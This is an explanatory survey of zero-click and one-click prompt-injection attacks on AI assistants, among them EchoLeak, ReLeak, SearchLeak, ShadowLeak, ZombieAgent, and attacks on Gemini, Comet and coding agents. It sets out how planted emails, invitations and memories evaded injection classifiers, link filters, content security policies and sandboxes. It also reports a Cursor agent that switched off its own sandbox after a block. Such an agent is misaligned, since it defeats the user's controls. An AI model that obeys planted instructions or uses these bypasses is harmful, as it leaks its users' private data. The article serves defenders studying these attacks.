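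According to Varonis, the note stayed active in every later conversation until the user deleted it. Changing the password, ending all sessions or re-enrolling the device did not stop it. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the chain as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

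Copilot's memory had other weaknesses. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a separate set of flaws, now patched as CVE-2026-24299, and includes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that both persisted and stole data. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, also used stored memories. Some companies have tried to plant memories that favour their own products.

### False content and hidden instructions

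A planted document or note can mislead the model with a false statement or redirect it with an instruction. Zou and colleagues compared false passages with texts that told the model which answer to give. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62% of the time and the false passages 97%. But the retriever found only 73% of the instruction texts, against 96% of the false passages. On HotpotQA, where it found nearly all of both, the instructions succeeded 93% of the time and the false passages 99%. Much of the gap on Natural Questions therefore seems to come from retrieval. The models tested are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

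A false warranty period in a warranty document produces a wrong answer, whereas an instruction may lead an agent to search a mailbox or send a file. But instructions are easier to spot, because a command addressed to an AI model looks out of place there. False claims include no such command, and Zou and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text could not reliably separate their poisoned passages from clean ones. Catching false claims requires an independent record of the facts, so an attacker who only wants to mislead can publish ordinary-looking articles, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does.

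The distinction between false information and injected commands weakens once an agent acts on what it reads. A false bank account number in a supplier's record contains no instruction, but an agent that pays invoices could send money to it. Memory weakens the distinction further, because software may summarise an injected command as a fact about the user, such as a preference. A filter that looks for commands would then miss it.

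### Deleting a document or note compared with retraining

After deleting a planted document, along with its passages and their vectors, an administrator can check whether the wrong answer is gone by asking the same question again. A developer who retrains a model to remove a backdoor can run a similar test only if they know the trigger.

Users can repair an assistant's memory themselves. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) explains that Copilot lists its stored memories and lets the user delete them one at a time or all at once. Clearing everything also deletes useful notes, but it takes far less work than retraining a model. However, the user first has to suspect a problem. Microsoft's patch closed the route CoSnitch used to plant notes, but a note already in memory would presumably stay there until the user found and deleted it.

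Deleting one entry may also not be enough. When an agent acts on a planted note, its memory system may record the action as a new note, and some systems rewrite older notes as they learn. In Yang and colleagues' tests with rewritten text, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material, depending on the system, included a version written after the original. Removing only the original would have left those versions in place. A thorough repair has to trace what the assistant wrote after reading the planted text, which is possible only if the system recorded where each note came from. Repairing the memory also can't undo actions the assistant has already taken, such as sending an invoice.

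## How a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot works

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats and their company's internal sites. Outsiders can't ask it questions, but anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email that Copilot can search. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot pass a company's private data to a stranger. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) explained how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

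### The five stages

To steal data this way, an attacker needs five things to happen in order:

1. **Delivery:** the attacker's text arrives somewhere the assistant can search, such as an inbox.
2. **Retrieval:** the assistant's software copies that text into the model's context.
3. **Obedience:** the model follows the instructions in the text.
4. **Access:** the model has private data in its context or can fetch it.
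5. **Exit:** the data travels through an exit channel to a place where the attacker can read it.

The chance of a successful theft is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages succeeded:

P(theft) = P(delivery) × P(retrieval) × P(obedience) × P(access) × P(exit)

If a defender reduces any one of these probabilities to zero, the attack fails, however weak the other defences are. Reducing one to 10% helps much less, because the attacker can easily send another email.

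The programmer Simon Willison uses a shorter list, applying the name "lethal trifecta" to any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In a commentary with the same title as Ravia's report, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first to avoid both limits of earlier attacks, which needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or could steal only very restricted data.

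### How the EchoLeak email reached the model

The attacker could easily deliver the message because Copilot's users could receive mail from any sender, and the message was ordinary text with no attachment for a malware scanner to examine.

Microsoft had a classifier that was supposed to detect prompt injections, which the company calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), and keep them from reaching the model. The classifier judged messages by their wording, and the researchers wrote theirs like most work email, as a request to the employee who received it. The message was an attack because a model with access to company files would also read it, and nothing in the wording revealed that. Ravia adds that good examples of real injections are scarce, so developers have little to train such a classifier on.

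Copilot's search then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. Because a short message about one subject would match only a few questions, the researchers sent one long email with sections on many everyday workplace subjects and repeated the instructions in each. If Copilot's search splits long messages into passages, each section can match different questions.

Suppose each section matches 2% of an employee's questions, and 20 sections cover separate subjects. Over ten questions, the chance that Copilot retrieves the email at least once is:

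- With one section: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- With 20 sections: 1 − 0.60^10 ≈ 99%

These percentages are invented. Ravia gives no measured rate and reports only that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The researchers managed this without knowing how Copilot's search worked, which Microsoft does not publish.

### Obedience, access and "LLM scope violation"

Once the email was in the context, the model followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. That information could come from earlier messages in the chat, documents Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question, or details it loads at the start, such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker had limited control over what leaked because the employee's question determined which documents Copilot retrieved.

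Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so no permission system failed at this stage. The attacker used the email to exploit that access. Ravia compares the attack to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files on its behalf.

He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to guide specific defences. Programmers similarly had to distinguish stack overflows from other buffer overflows before they could build a specific protection against them. A defence that looks for suspicious wording will miss a message like this one, but a defence against scope violations would check whether text from outside the company is steering the use of data from inside it.

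Such attacks are hard to block because employees often want outside text to determine which internal data Copilot uses. For example, an employee might ask Copilot to draft a reply to a customer's email using the internal price list. Only the user's consent separates this from an attack, and software can't easily tell how much a user meant to authorise.

### How the data got out

Copilot could not send email for the attacker, so the researchers used web addresses to get data out. When a browser requests an address, the server can record the full address. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server with a password at the end of the address, the attacker learns the password as soon as anyone follows the link.

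Microsoft had anticipated this with a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the app turns into headings, links and images. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only one of them, while the app displayed others as well. The researchers used a form that the filter missed, which gave them a working one-click attack.

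They removed the need for a click by using images instead of links. A browser automatically requests the address of each image on a page. The request already contains the data, so the server doesn't need to send back a picture. The filter had the same gap for images as for links.

Then the browser blocked the request. A web page can have a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. Copilot's policy allowed images from a few dozen Microsoft and partner addresses, but not from the attacker's server.

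The researchers therefore searched the permitted sites for one that would forward a request to an outside address. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal sites, had a feature that did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did it without an invitation. The browser asked the Teams service for an image, which the policy allowed, and the Teams service then requested the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data. The policy did not block this second request because it restricted only the browser's connections.

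Copilot normally shows which sources it used, but the email contained an instruction to leave the email out of the answer, and Copilot followed it. Reddy and Gujral point out that the victim would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

| Stage | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and retrieval | Injection classifier | It judged wording, and the email read like a request to a colleague |
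| Obedience | None that held | The model treated text in an email as instructions |
| Access | The employee's own permissions | Copilot used them correctly, but for the attacker |
| Exit | Link and image filter | It recognised only one way of writing them |
| Exit | Content security policy | It trusted a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses |

### From discovery to repair

The researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, they told Fortune (2025). The repair took longer:

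- **January 2025:** Aim built a working demonstration and reported it to Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft had a first fix ready.
- **May:** Microsoft's engineers found further flaws, which delayed the release. They then deployed a fix on the company's servers.
- **11 June:** Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2025-32711, and Aim went public.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* quotes Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, as saying the nearly five months was on the "very high side of something like this". Kundu also reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's pathways in each affected app, but failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were so many pathways.

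Reddy and Gujral describe two later changes. Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change limits what Copilot retrieves, so it should work regardless of how an attacker gets data out. But an assistant that ignores customers' mail is much less useful to a salesperson.

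Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Victims would have had little chance of noticing an attack, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none happened. Microsoft's confirmation is better evidence because the stolen data would have passed through the company's Teams service, but outsiders can't check that confirmation.

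### ReLeak

In September 2025, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose team continued as Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim did not have to open, followed later by an ordinary request to Copilot. Microsoft's injection defences again failed to stop the attack. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not carry out direct orders in an email but followed instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

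The chains differed in how the data left:

- **Images fetched through Bing.** Copilot put private data in the address of an image. When the browser loaded the answer, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched that address and so delivered the data to the attacker's server.
- **Generated files.** Copilot wrote a document containing an address with private data in it and saved it to the company's storage. Microsoft's own background software later processed the file and requested the address, even if the chat had ended. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
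- **The code sandbox.** Copilot can write and run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as blocking outbound traffic. The researchers got around the block, and the code sent the data straight to an outside server.

A content security policy does not stop the last two, because browsers enforce it and neither of them involves the browser. In the file chain, Microsoft's servers send the request after Copilot has finished answering. A filter that checks only the answer on the screen would also miss the address inside the document.

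These attacks may also have had access to more data than EchoLeak. Ravia's email told the model to choose from what was already in its context. In ReLeak, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the instructions could make Copilot retrieve confidential information that the employee had permission to see. The attacker would then depend less on the employee asking a question that brought such information into the context.

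Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of the fixes. Together, these dates give the shortest and longest possible times between a report and its fix.

| Exit channel | CVE | Fix | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
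| Generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks |
| Images through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

All three fixes came sooner than EchoLeak's. Microsoft made them on its own servers, and according to its advisory for the sandbox flaw, customers don't need to do anything. When Cato published, the sandbox flaw was the only one of the three with a full public record. Cato knew of no affected customers.

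The researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. Agents suit this task because a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another, and software can keep trying new wordings. Attackers can use the same method, but Microsoft has an advantage because it can test its own product before release and without limits.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The evidence is that an email from a stranger could still direct Copilot in the summer of 2026, more than a year after EchoLeak became public. But Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Three successes also don't show how many attempts failed. If the agents needed 20 attempts per success in 2025 and 20,000 in 2026, that would be real progress, but the published result would look the same.

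### One-click chains: Reprompt and SearchLeak

After EchoLeak and before ReLeak, Varonis found several attacks on Copilot that began with a link, including CoSnitch, Reprompt and SearchLeak. In the last two, the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so training employees to check where a link goes would have done little to stop them.

The Reprompt attack affected the consumer version of Copilot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could put a question in the web address of a Copilot page and send the link to a victim. Copilot answered the question as soon as the page opened. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's safeguard against leaking data covered only the initial request, not repeats of it. The first instructions also told Copilot to fetch more from the attacker's server,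 so the attacker could adapt to each answer and continue after the victim closed the chat. The link therefore didn't show what data the attacker would eventually take. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by January 2026.

Taler (2026) describes SearchLeak, an attack that used the same kind of link against the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It could expose email, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes. In the question, the attacker told Copilot to search the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address.

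As another safeguard, Copilot wrapped its finished answer in a marker that made the browser show any image code as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, the browser received the image code and requested the image before it received the marker. This is a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The content security policy should still have blocked the request, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetched the address for the attacker.

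These links bypass the retrieval stage. The attacker doesn't need the user to ask a question that retrieves a planted email, because the link submits the attacker's text as the question. Even a model that ignored every instruction in an email would have answered, since the software presented the text as the user's own request. The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to separate a user's instructions from other text, but here the app had already removed that distinction. The app could have shown the question and waited for the user to press a key. EchoLeak has no equally simple remedy, because the user's request was genuine and the attacker's text arrived with the search results.

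#### Why SearchLeak's severity ratings differed

Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) "critical". TechRadar reported the rating as "10/10 critical", but The Next Web gives a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium.

Two scales are involved. "Critical" is the top label in Microsoft's own system, and TechRadar seems to have turned the top label into a top score. CVSS computes its number from a fixed list of properties, one of which is whether the victim has to do anything. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit easily over the internet without an account, and that exposes a lot of data without altering any. The formula adds a figure for impact to one for ease of exploitation:

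- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- Ease if the victim does nothing: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
- Ease if the victim must act: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the total is 7.5 without a click and 6.5 with one. SearchLeak has the second score, 6.5.

That lost point probably shouldn't reassure a company much, because the link goes to a real Microsoft address and an attacker who sends it to 500 employees needs only one to click. The same mismatch between scales explains why ReLeak's sandbox flaw is "high" in one account and "critical" in another. Its CVSS score of 8.6 is in the CVSS "high" band, but Microsoft rated it critical.

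### Closing exits one at a time

| Attack | What the victim had to do | Exit channel | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Image fetched through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Follow a link | Requests to the attacker's server | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Follow a link | Image fetched through Bing | June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Code sandbox | September 2026 |
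| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Background processing of a generated file | November 2026 |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Image fetched through Bing | November 2026 |

The table is incomplete. The attacks that Embrace The Red described sent data out through Copilot's preview of web code. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so data leaked when the user opened one. Before ReLeak, researchers at the company Rubrik had also escaped the code sandbox with an attack called ChatMate, which Microsoft fixed in April 2026, according to a Japanese report carried by Head Topics.

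In almost every case, Microsoft blocked the route researchers had used to get data out, and the next team found another. Some of these routes were already known. The list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025 included Bing, which SearchLeak used a year later. ReLeak's researchers then reported a leak through Bing weeks after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June. They may have used a different Bing feature, but the June fix had not stopped Bing from relaying data. The use of images to carry data out is older still. In 2025, Zenity Labs credited it to work Johann Rehberger had done more than two years earlier.

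A little arithmetic shows why this is a hard way to win. An attacker needs only one open exit. If Microsoft has a 90% chance of securing each one properly, and the exits are independent, the chance that at least one remains open is:

- With 3 exits: 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%
- With 10 exits: 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Each new ability, such as generating documents or running code, gives Copilot another way to leak data. Customers want these features, so the number of ways will probably keep rising.

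The patches were still worth making, because each one ended a working attack and finding the later chains took new research. A stricter design could also help by blocking all outside requests except those specifically needed, instead of blocking known routes one by one. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict content security policy would have stopped EchoLeak's automatic leak, but they based this on public accounts and ran no tests. Without equivalent limits on Microsoft's servers and on the sandbox, such a policy would miss two of ReLeak's three routes for sending data out.

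The stage of the attack that changed least is the one where Copilot follows the email's instructions. In both January 2025 and the summer of 2026, a stranger's email could direct what Copilot did with its user's data, provided that the email read like normal business. Microsoft concentrated on blocking the routes by which data could leave because neither it nor any other provider has a reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in the text it reads. Even blocking every route would prevent only theft, since an email might still change what Copilot tells the employee about a document.

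## Zero-click attacks on other assistants, browsers and agents

Researchers have made assistants from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Atlassian and xAI follow a stranger's instructions, much as the EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks did with Copilot. What an attacker gains depends largely on what the assistant can do. Some can only request a web page, while others can write to a shared calendar, open files on the user's computer or run commands.

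### Requests from the provider's own servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an attacker could exploit this combined access with a single email.

The email looked like routine news about a company restructuring, but it contained instructions to the agent hidden by formatting, for example as white text on a white background. When the user later asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent read this email along with a genuine one that contained an employee's name and address. It then added those details to a web address on the attacker's server and opened it.

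EchoLeak depended on the user's browser loading an image, whereas Deep Research opened the attacker's web address itself, from OpenAI's servers. The victim therefore saw nothing, and the victim's company had no traffic to inspect on its own network. OpenAI already restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could display images, but the researchers found no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open.

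At first, the model refused plain requests to send personal data to an outside address, and it sometimes searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. ChatGPT displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see why an attempt had failed and revise the email. The final version claimed official authority, told the agent to keep trying, and had it encode the data first, so that the personal details were not visible to the software handling the request. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests. If there were only ten, a perfect result would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

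Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded to this kind of leak by making ChatGPT open web addresses exactly as it received them and refuse to add anything to them.

### Why the ban on altered addresses failed

The ban was designed for attacks that put stolen data in the address, but an agent can also reveal data through its choice of which addresses to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes an email that supplied ready-made addresses and told ChatGPT which ones to open for which pieces of data. ChatGPT complied with the ban, but the attacker still reconstructed the data from the order of the requests.

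Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel. If the agent chooses among *N* equally likely addresses, then:

information per request = log₂ *N* bits

With 32 addresses, each request conveys 5 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so four requests could send it. A long document would take thousands of requests, whereas ShadowLeak could send several details in one. The ban therefore slowed the attacker down, and OpenAI could also look for a rapid series of requests to one site.

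Closing the channel completely would mean never letting private data influence which outside pages the agent opens. That would rule out many legitimate tasks, such as checking the website of an airline named in the user's booking confirmation.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware reported it. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how the fix works. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter check without mentioning ZombieAgent. The agent may automatically open an address only if that exact address already appears in an index of public web pages, which a crawler compiles without access to any user's conversations. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning.

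OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Copilot's defences had failed in a similar way when trusted Microsoft services fetched outside addresses. The index should stop an agent from opening an address that contains someone's private data, since a crawler would have had no reason to visit it. In principle, though, an agent's choice among indexed pages can still convey information. OpenAI's stated guarantee covers only data in the address, and the company describes the check as one layer among several. In a separate post, OpenAI says the agent either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. This also applies to Deep Research and OpenAI's Atlas browser.

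#### A planted rule in ChatGPT's memory

Another version of ZombieAgent lasted beyond one conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT's memory in any chat that had already used a connector, which links ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. It had also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

Neither rule stopped ChatGPT from reading its memory first and using a connector afterwards. The researchers planted an instruction in memory to read a particular email before every answer, and put the addresses in that email. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task each time the user wrote something. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

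This version was a one-click attack because the user had to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT. The version that only stole data was zero-click in the looser sense, since the user just had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail.

### The same exit in Rovo and Grok

Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores company documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent tickets and documents to the attacker's site by adding them to a web address. Rovo had no rule against opening an address it had put together itself. OpenAI had already banned this practice in ChatGPT.

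The attack still worked if an administrator turned off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching but not from opening web pages.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but the victim in its demonstration uploaded the malicious file, which is closer to a one-click attack. The label would fit better if the instructions arrived in an outside customer's support ticket, which the company notes is also possible. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It published its findings after more than two months without a fix.

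Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) similarly found that a web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's chat history when the user asked for a summary of the page. Adversa AI reported this to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August.

The evidence for each case is the finder's own account, and both finders sell services related to AI security. The reports may still be accurate, and Rovo's flaw closely resembles ones that other vendors have confirmed. But readers have less reason to rely on them than on cases where the vendor reproduced the attack or published an advisory.

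### Copying private meetings into a shared event

Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's calendar and create events in it. The Hacker News describes an attack, found by the company Miggo, that needed no request to an outside server. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked a harmless question, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the description with the rest of the calendar. It summarised the user's private meetings for a day, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the user an ordinary answer.

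Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. A filter on web addresses would not have stopped this, because the data never left Google Calendar. Gemini used the user's own permission to read the meetings, then summarized them in an event that more people could see.

Google runs a separate model to detect malicious prompts before they affect Gemini. Dataconomy (2026) reports that the model missed this attack because the instructions looked harmless. As with the EchoLeak email, the attack could be recognized by who wrote the text but not by its wording. Google has since added protections against similar attacks, though the published accounts give few details.

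Shared documents, tickets and form fields could serve the same purpose. The Hacker News also cites researchers at the security company Praetorian, who got an assistant to write its system prompt into form fields. They argue that anything an assistant can write to may be used to leak data, however tightly the developer restricts the chat window.

### Reading files on the user's computer

Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity, is an agentic browser, meaning a model can click, type and move between pages for the user. Like other browsers, it can also display files stored on the user's computer. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation and ended with the theft of a local file. Zenity groups this attack with other flaws in agentic browsers under the name PleaseFix.

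The top of the invitation described a normal job interview. Instructions below a long stretch of blank lines directed the agent to the attacker's website, supposedly to complete the acceptance. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it followed those instructions. The website led it through the user's folders to a file containing passwords, and Comet sent the file's contents to the attacker in a web address. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after sending the data, while in another it did everything in the background without a warning.

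The researchers developed the attack using two of their own Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, so they could revise the invitation as often as they liked before sending it to anyone else. A real attacker could do the same, so a model that ignores 99% of first drafts may still follow the final version nearly every time. Zenity gives no measured success rate but notes that this much testing gives the vendor a chance to notice the attacker.

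Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical. Its fix blocks the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output, but users can still open them. TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks* reports that Zenity had also used the technique to steal passwords from a password manager. Blocking local files would not by itself stop that version. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. This protection is weaker because it still depends partly on the agent identifying which actions are sensitive.

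Perplexity released the hard block on 23 January 2026, but four days later Zenity reported that writing a file's address in a different way bypassed it. Perplexity issued a second patch, which Zenity confirmed was effective on 13 February, 114 days after the original report. Copilot's link filter had a similar gap, but Perplexity's rule was easier to repair because it covered only one ability, and the agent was still useful without it.

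Local files remain exposed in some other products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers tests by the company Forever Security on the small browsers inside five AI coding tools. In a one-click attack on OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a malicious file in a project could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked on it. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

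Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the tools ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it, but Anthropic accepted a report on the subject that another company filed a day later. Forever's Gal Weizman argues that the question offers no protection, because the assistant is unusable in a project the developer hasn't marked as trusted. He is probably right that most people agree without reading the question, though a developer who reads it carefully at least gets a warning.

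### Coding agents that run without a user

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project or propose a change in a pull request. Many projects now have an agent that processes these without anyone prompting it, so an attack through an issue is zero-click even by the strict standard used for phones.

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such agents from three companies in the companies' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) and SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describe what he found:

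- **Anthropic's Claude Code Action:** The agent's software approved a command that looked safe, then published the output in the public discussion by default. Together, these two steps could reveal secrets. An attacker could also run code on the machine processing the issue, which might expose access tokens and allow changes to the repository.
- **Google's Gemini CLI:** The software did not enforce a restriction set by the project's operator when the agent actually ran a command. An attacker could then obtain credentials. Google's advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0 out of 10.
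- **OpenAI's Codex:** One agent could leave behind a file containing the attacker's instructions, and a second agent working in the same place would trust it.

Meged considers the injected text only the means of delivery and places the flaws in the software around the model, which decides what the agent may run and where its output goes. This is encouraging for defenders, because ordinary code can enforce a restriction every time, while a model may not always follow one.

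The repairs were still difficult. Anthropic paid Meged for findings over several rounds, and he used each patch to work out where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets with no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs. He says that each fix closed the specific hole, but that paying for one bug at a time can make a recurring weakness look like a series of solved problems. All three vendors issued fixes. Novee also found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories, whose owners need to review their settings.

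Levi's *GitLost* describes a related flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. The attack depended on the agent reading public text while having access to private code, which a project could avoid by limiting the agent to one repository.

Human approval doesn't always stop these attacks either. The Hacker News describes a critical flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, which let an injected instruction change hidden settings through commands that Cursor trusted automatically. A harmless-looking command that the developer later approved could run the attacker's code. In Forever's separate test, the developer pressed one key to approve a command, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page had told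 it to. The command only opened the Calculator app, and Help Net Security notes that the attack did not work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

### Controlling a home through a calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used calendar invitations to make Gemini operate devices in a home. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the attacker's text into its context. When the user then sent an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", Gemini switched off lights, opened shutters or turned on a boiler. The delay helped because Gemini was more likely to use a tool in response to a new message from the user than while it was reading the calendar.

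Limits on web requests don't help here, because no data has to leave. The vendor has to control the action itself, for example by having the software ask the user before it opens a window. Google added protections after the researchers reported the attacks, but Dataconomy reports that Miggo's later attack got past them.

An assistant can reasonably interrupt the user to ask for confirmation before it operates a boiler or a front door. If it also asks about every lamp, people will probably start approving requests without reading them, as they do with the trust prompt in coding tools.

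### The email worm

An attack that can send messages may also be able to spread. Greshake and colleagues had described this possibility, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated it in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). They wrote an email containing malicious text that made an assistant copy the text into its reply. The recipient's assistant stored that reply, later retrieved it as background for another message, and copied the text again.

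The researchers showed this in a laboratory, using email assistants they built themselves and three models of the time, Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA. For the attack to spread, each assistant had to store incoming mail, retrieve the infected message when writing to someone else, and include the malicious text in what it sent. If a product showed users each draft before sending it, they would have a chance to stop the spread.

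ZombieAgent later applied part of this idea to a commercial product, ChatGPT. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaked them, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each one. Because the server sent the messages, this is not a worm in the same sense, and shutting down the server would stop it. But the attacker doesn't need an assistant that can send mail. Radware demonstrated the technique but gave no figures for how far it would spread.

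Whether either attack grows depends on the average number of new victims per victim:

*R* = messages sent × share of recipients who use a vulnerable assistant × chance that the attack works on them

If each victim leads to 20 messages, 10% of recipients use the assistant and the attack works on 60% of those, then *R* = 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the attack spreads. If a filter halves the success rate, *R* falls to 0.6 and the attack dies out. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defence that often fails can still stop an outbreak. The same filter would be much less useful to someone an attacker has singled out and can email repeatedly.

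### The cases compared

In the table, "none reported" means that the published accounts mention no attack on a real victim. As with EchoLeak, this is only weak evidence that none happened.

| Case | Entry | Within reach | Exit channel | User action needed | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Email | Connected mailbox | Request from OpenAI's servers | Ask Deep Research to go through mail | August 2025 | None reported |
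| ZombieAgent | Email; shared file for the memory version | Connected services, chats and memories | Choice among ready-made addresses | Ask ChatGPT to use Gmail; share a file for the memory version | December 2025 | None reported |
| Rovo | Uploaded file | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Web request | Upload the file and ask for help | None when PromptArmor published | None reported |
| Grok | Web page | Chat history | Web request | Ask for a summary | None by 19 August 2026 | None reported |
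| Gemini calendar | Invitation | Private meetings | New event visible to the attacker | Ask about the schedule | By January 2026 | None reported |
| PleaseFix in Comet | Invitation | Local files | Web request | Ask Comet to accept the meeting | February 2026 | None reported |
| Novee's coding-agent tests | GitHub issue or pull request | Project secrets and code | Public discussion or outside requests | None | Fixed by all three vendors; project owners must check their settings | None reported |
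| *Invitation Is All You Need* | Invitation | Smart-home devices | None needed | Ask about the calendar, then reply | Google added protections | None reported |
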